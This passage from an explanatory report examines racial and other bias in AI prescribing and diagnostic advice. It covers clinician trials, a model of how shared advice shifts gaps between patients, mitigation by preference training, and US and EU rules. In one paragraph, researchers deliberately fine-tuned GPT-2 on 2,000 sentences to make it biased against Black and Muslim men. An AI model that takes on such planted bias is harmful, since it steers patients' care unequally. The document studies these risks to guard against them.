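Without advice, clinicians showed no significant bias. When given biased instructions, their odds of calling the police were about one and a half times as high for Black men as for White men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and the result for Muslim men was similar. The non-experts' odds ratios were 1.55 for Black men and 1.72 for Muslim men, so clinical training gave no clear protection against biased instructions.

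The evidence on race only weakly supports Adam and colleagues' conclusion that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. Clinicians seemed less biased with flags, but the published intervals imply a p value of about 0.25 for the difference between 1.54 and 1.12, so chance could explain it. The evidence is better for Muslim men (p about 0.03) and strongest for whether clinicians followed the biased model at all (p below 0.001).

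Flags may lead clinicians to ignore good recommendations as well as bad ones. Clinicians seemed to follow the unbiased model less when it raised a flag than when it gave an instruction.

The experiment did not involve prescribing, and the summaries explicitly stated the man's race, which may have made participants more careful. In a prescribing tool, a recommendation might read "do not prescribe an opioid" and a flag might read "high risk of opioid misuse". A doctor who already suspects a patient of misuse could find the flag just as persuasive as the recommendation, so the benefit of flags might not extend to prescribing.

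### Explanations did not rescue the doctors

Developers often propose that AI tools explain their advice so that clinicians can spot mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician judged whether nine patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

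Standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, more than twice the gain from standard predictions, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023).

Clinicians still did badly, even though these explanations made the fault unusually easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes some that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on why someone cannot breathe.

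A language model's explanation could be even less useful, because it may not mention race even when race changed the answer, as Ahsan and Wallace found. But Jabbour's experiment tested image-based explanations of diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often doctors would miss a bad argument for a prescription.

### The same good advice for two patients

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied the more hopeful case, in which the advice is the same for every patient. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a White man and half a Black woman, reading the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after consulting GPT-4. They all read the same prepared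 response for the first two questions, and could ask the model whatever they liked for the other two.

| Average score | White man | Black woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

GPT-4's advice raised both groups' scores by 18 percentage points. Much of the gain came from the first question, where only 12% of the physicians had initially chosen to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most had recommended a daily low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days.

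Goh and colleagues emphasise that the advice did not introduce or worsen bias. But it also left the existing difference between the patients almost unchanged, with physicians making better decisions for the Black woman both before and after the advice. If a real gap disadvantaged Black women instead, advice that helped both groups equally would leave it intact.

The finding that the groups gained equally is also uncertain. If individual improvements had a standard deviation of 0.8 questions, a trial with 25 physicians per group would reliably detect only differences of about 0.63 questions or more, which is nearly as large as the whole improvement of about 0.7. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain could have come from having a second chance to answer.

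The initial difference is hard to interpret because race, sex and the actor all changed together. Individual performances similarly complicated the chest-pain experiment by Schulman and colleagues. An earlier study with the same videos found bias, and Goh and colleagues suggest that their own physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. They also acknowledge that physician bias may not be consistent.

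The study used GPT-4 responses prepared in April 2023. While it ran, repeated prompts produced the same suggestions whatever the patient's stated race or gender. But by May 2024, the updated system sometimes recommended the stress test instead of sending the patient to the emergency department, the mistake most of the physicians had made. A hospital that tests a tool once cannot assume that doctors will get the same advice a year later.

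### Who uses such tools to prescribe

Doctors who use language models are easier to count than the prescriptions that depend on them. Many US physicians use OpenEvidence every day, but one might be checking a dose while another is looking for the name of a trial. Young and Matthews describe models built into software for documentation, triage and decision support, and say that hospitals increasingly run open models on their own computers for privacy and cost reasons. In one pilot they cite, a hospital system gave access to a model to 22 residents and radiologists, who mostly interpret scans rather than prescribe drugs.

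In Goh's survey, 90% of the physicians expected tools like ChatGPT to play a significant role in clinical decisions. But they had all volunteered through Stanford email lists for a study of AI advice, so they may have been more open to AI than other physicians. Their expectations also don't show how much physicians use these tools.

A model can affect a prescription without recommending one. If it summarises a record and keeps a previous doctor's remark that the patient "insists" on opioids, the next doctor may prescribe less. A count of how often doctors ask for prescribing advice would not include such cases.

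### One error for everyone, or fewer differences between doctors

People who study these models disagree about what would happen if many doctors took advice from the same one. Young and Matthews fear that a model trained on unequal care would carry the disparity into every consultation, "without the variability that lets an individual clinician's bias be noticed". Mass General Brigham describes work by researchers who hope that models, used as a second set of eyes, could reduce individual doctors' bias and make opioid recommendations more uniform.

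Both could be right, because a shared model pulls every doctor towards its own pattern. Suppose a doctor gives the model's advice a weight of *w*, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (always follows it):

final racial gap = (1 − *w*) × doctor's own gap + *w* × model's gap

In a hypothetical example, one doctor prescribes opioids to White patients 20 percentage points more often than to Black patients, a second prescribes them 8 points more often, and a third 4 points less often. Each doctor gives the model's advice a weight of 0.5.

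| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | +20 | +8 | −4 | +8 |
| Advice from a model with no gap | +10 | +4 | −2 | +4 |
| Advice from a model with a 12-point gap | +16 | +10 | +4 | +10 |

Either model halves the spread between the doctors. The unbiased model also halves the average gap, but the biased one widens it and leaves every doctor favouring White patients. So more consistent prescribing across doctors is not evidence of fairer prescribing.

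The formula assumes that doctors follow the model's advice equally often for both groups, but they may not. Suppose a model recommends an opioid for half of White patients and half of Black patients, and doctors prescribe it only when the model recommends it. If they accept 80% of those recommendations for White patients and 60% for Black patients, 40% of White patients and 30% of Black patients get the drug. An audit of the model alone would miss this bias in prescribing because the model recommends the drug at the same rate for both groups.

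Audits so far support the hopeful view more on race and the fearful view more on homelessness. Models also differ so much in how often they recommend a high opioid dose that two hospitals using different models could end up prescribing less alike than before, even as the doctors within each hospital prescribed more alike.

To decide between the two expectations, researchers would need to randomly assign real visits to advice or no advice and test whether the racial gap in prescriptions changed. They would also need to record what the doctor intended before seeing the advice, what the model recommended and what the doctor finally prescribed. They could then tell whether any remaining gap came from the model, from the doctor's first judgement or from unequal use of the advice. Patients' outcomes would help them judge whether a smaller gap meant better care or equally poor care.

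Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 40% of White patients and 32% of Black patients get an opioid without advice, and advice raises the rate for Black patients to 36% without changing the rate for White patients. Researchers would need about 18,000 visits, split equally among the four combinations of race and advice, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap had halved. They would need more if the same doctors treated many of the patients, because a doctor's decisions tend to be similar.

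A study of simulated prescribing would cost less. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which intensive care doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each doctor made some decisions without help, some with information about other doctors' choices, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice and an explanation. Researchers could adapt this experiment to test for bias by varying the patient's identity and showing some doctors deliberately biased dose recommendations.

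### Hiding the patient's identity from the model

The simplest way to reduce bias in a model is to remove race, sex and other identifying details from the prompt. This stops the model from responding to an explicit label, but the rest of the text can still reveal these details, as the nursing notes in Adam and colleagues' earlier study did. Young and Matthews cite a similar result for job applications, where nine open models could detect demographic identity from the prose of anonymised résumés.

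Removing details such as a patient's sex also makes a model's estimates less accurate when those details help predict disease. In the earlier example of chest pain, the same symptoms meant a 50% chance of heart disease for a man and a 31% chance for a woman. If equal numbers of men and women have these symptoms, a model that doesn't know the patient's sex would estimate about 41% for everyone.

Suppose a drug is worth its risks only when the chance of disease is above 45%. Without data on patients' sex, the model would recommend it for nobody, although the men should get it. If the threshold were 40%, the model would recommend it for everyone, although the women should not get it.

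The case for hiding race is often stronger, since a patient's race should rarely affect how much pain relief they need. Hospitals would still have to record race somewhere to check whether groups receive different treatment.

### Instructions and preference training

A developer can instead let the model see the patient's identity and tell it to ignore stereotypes. In Ahsan and Wallace's tests, this usually narrowed the racial gap but sometimes overcorrected. Prompts are easy to change and require no access to the model's parameters. But a doctor who types a question into a general chatbot will not usually add such an instruction, and one that works for race may not reduce bias related to homelessness. A developer can also give the model clinical guidelines, a more specific kind of instruction that removed a demographic gap in one of Roy and colleagues' tests.

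Preference training changes the model itself. In a common version, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark one as preferred and the other as rejected. They then adjust the model's parameters to increase this margin:

margin = log(new probability of preferred answer / old probability) − log(new probability of rejected answer / old probability)

Suppose a model recommends an opioid for a Black patient half the time, but almost always when the same case doesn't mention race. Developers could mark the recommendation as preferred and the refusal as rejected. If training raised the chance of a recommendation from 50% to 60%, the preferred answer's margin over the rejected one, measured relative to the original model, would rise from zero to log(0.6/0.5) − log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.41. Training repeats this over many cases until the answer depends less on race.

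According to Young and Matthews, Poulain and colleagues proposed preference training to reduce the biases they had looked for in eight clinical models. Its success depends on which answers the developers prefer. If every training pair rewards the same answer whatever the patient's identity, the model could learn to ignore sex when choosing an epilepsy drug for someone who might become pregnant. Developers therefore need to include cases in which the answer should change with the patient's identity, and to check that the answer is a good one where it should stay the same.

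Further training can create bias as well as remove it. Adam and colleagues made GPT-2 consistently biased against Black and Muslim men by fine-tuning it on only 2,000 short example sentences. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the bias was deliberate, but the result is a good reason to repeat an audit after anyone fine-tunes a model for a particular hospital.

### The US rule on decision support tools

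In the United States, the most specific legal duty is section 92.210 of the federal health regulations. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The official text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), sets three requirements for a covered organisation, such as a hospital with federal funding:

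- It must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first duty took effect in July 2024. The other two followed on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). The rule defines a tool as anything, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions, which is broad enough to include both paper charts and language models.

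The second duty fits a calculator with a box for race better than a language model. It is unclear whether a note that only hints at the patient's race counts as an input that "measures" race. If it doesn't, the duty to reduce risk might not apply, because it covers only tools identified under the second duty. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

The list of protected characteristics also omits homelessness and income, which are among the details that have changed models' answers most. A tool that recommended unnecessary psychiatric assessments for homeless patients would therefore not break the rule on that ground alone.

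Protection for transgender patients has narrowed. In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. But the government can no longer use the affected provisions against gender-identity discrimination, which makes it harder to challenge a tool that treats transgender patients differently.

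A second change narrowed what counts as racial discrimination. In July 2026, HHS, the US health department, ended "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Under disparate impact, a policy could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a racial group, even if nobody intended that. HHS now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

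The July rule did not amend section 92.210. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) says the changes are limited to Title VI, and CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), still listed the section when checked on 21 August. However, Section 1557 takes its protected grounds and enforcement procedures from Title VI and other civil rights laws, so it is open to dispute whether a hospital breaks section 92.210 when a tool disadvantages Black patients and nobody at the hospital intended it.

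That question matters a lot for language models, which have no intentions in the legal sense. A hospital that bought a tool in good faith might argue that it had not discriminated on purpose. That argument would be weaker if the hospital had learned from an audit that the tool was biased and kept using it unchanged. The duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce risk has no stated intent requirement, so it may be the more useful part of the rule for patients.

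### The EU's delayed requirements

The EU AI Act sets duties for developers as well as users, and its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as "high-risk". AI-enabled medical devices remain in that class, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. But the EU has postponed those high-risk requirements through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which appeared on 24 July 2026 and is now in force.

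The high-risk duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that this is a year later than before. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, have until 2 December 2027. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on their own initiative may not count as a medical device, in which case it would not come under these duties in 2028.

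Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. This could make bias easier to find, because developers need such data to compare a tool's recommendations across ethnic groups, and European privacy law restricts its use.

The EU's rules for medical AI are not yet settled. The amendment lets the European Commission limit the AI Act's application where other product laws, such as those on medical devices, contain similar requirements for AI, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The Commission has separately proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. If that proposal passes, the bias requirements for a prescribing tool will depend largely on the revised device law.
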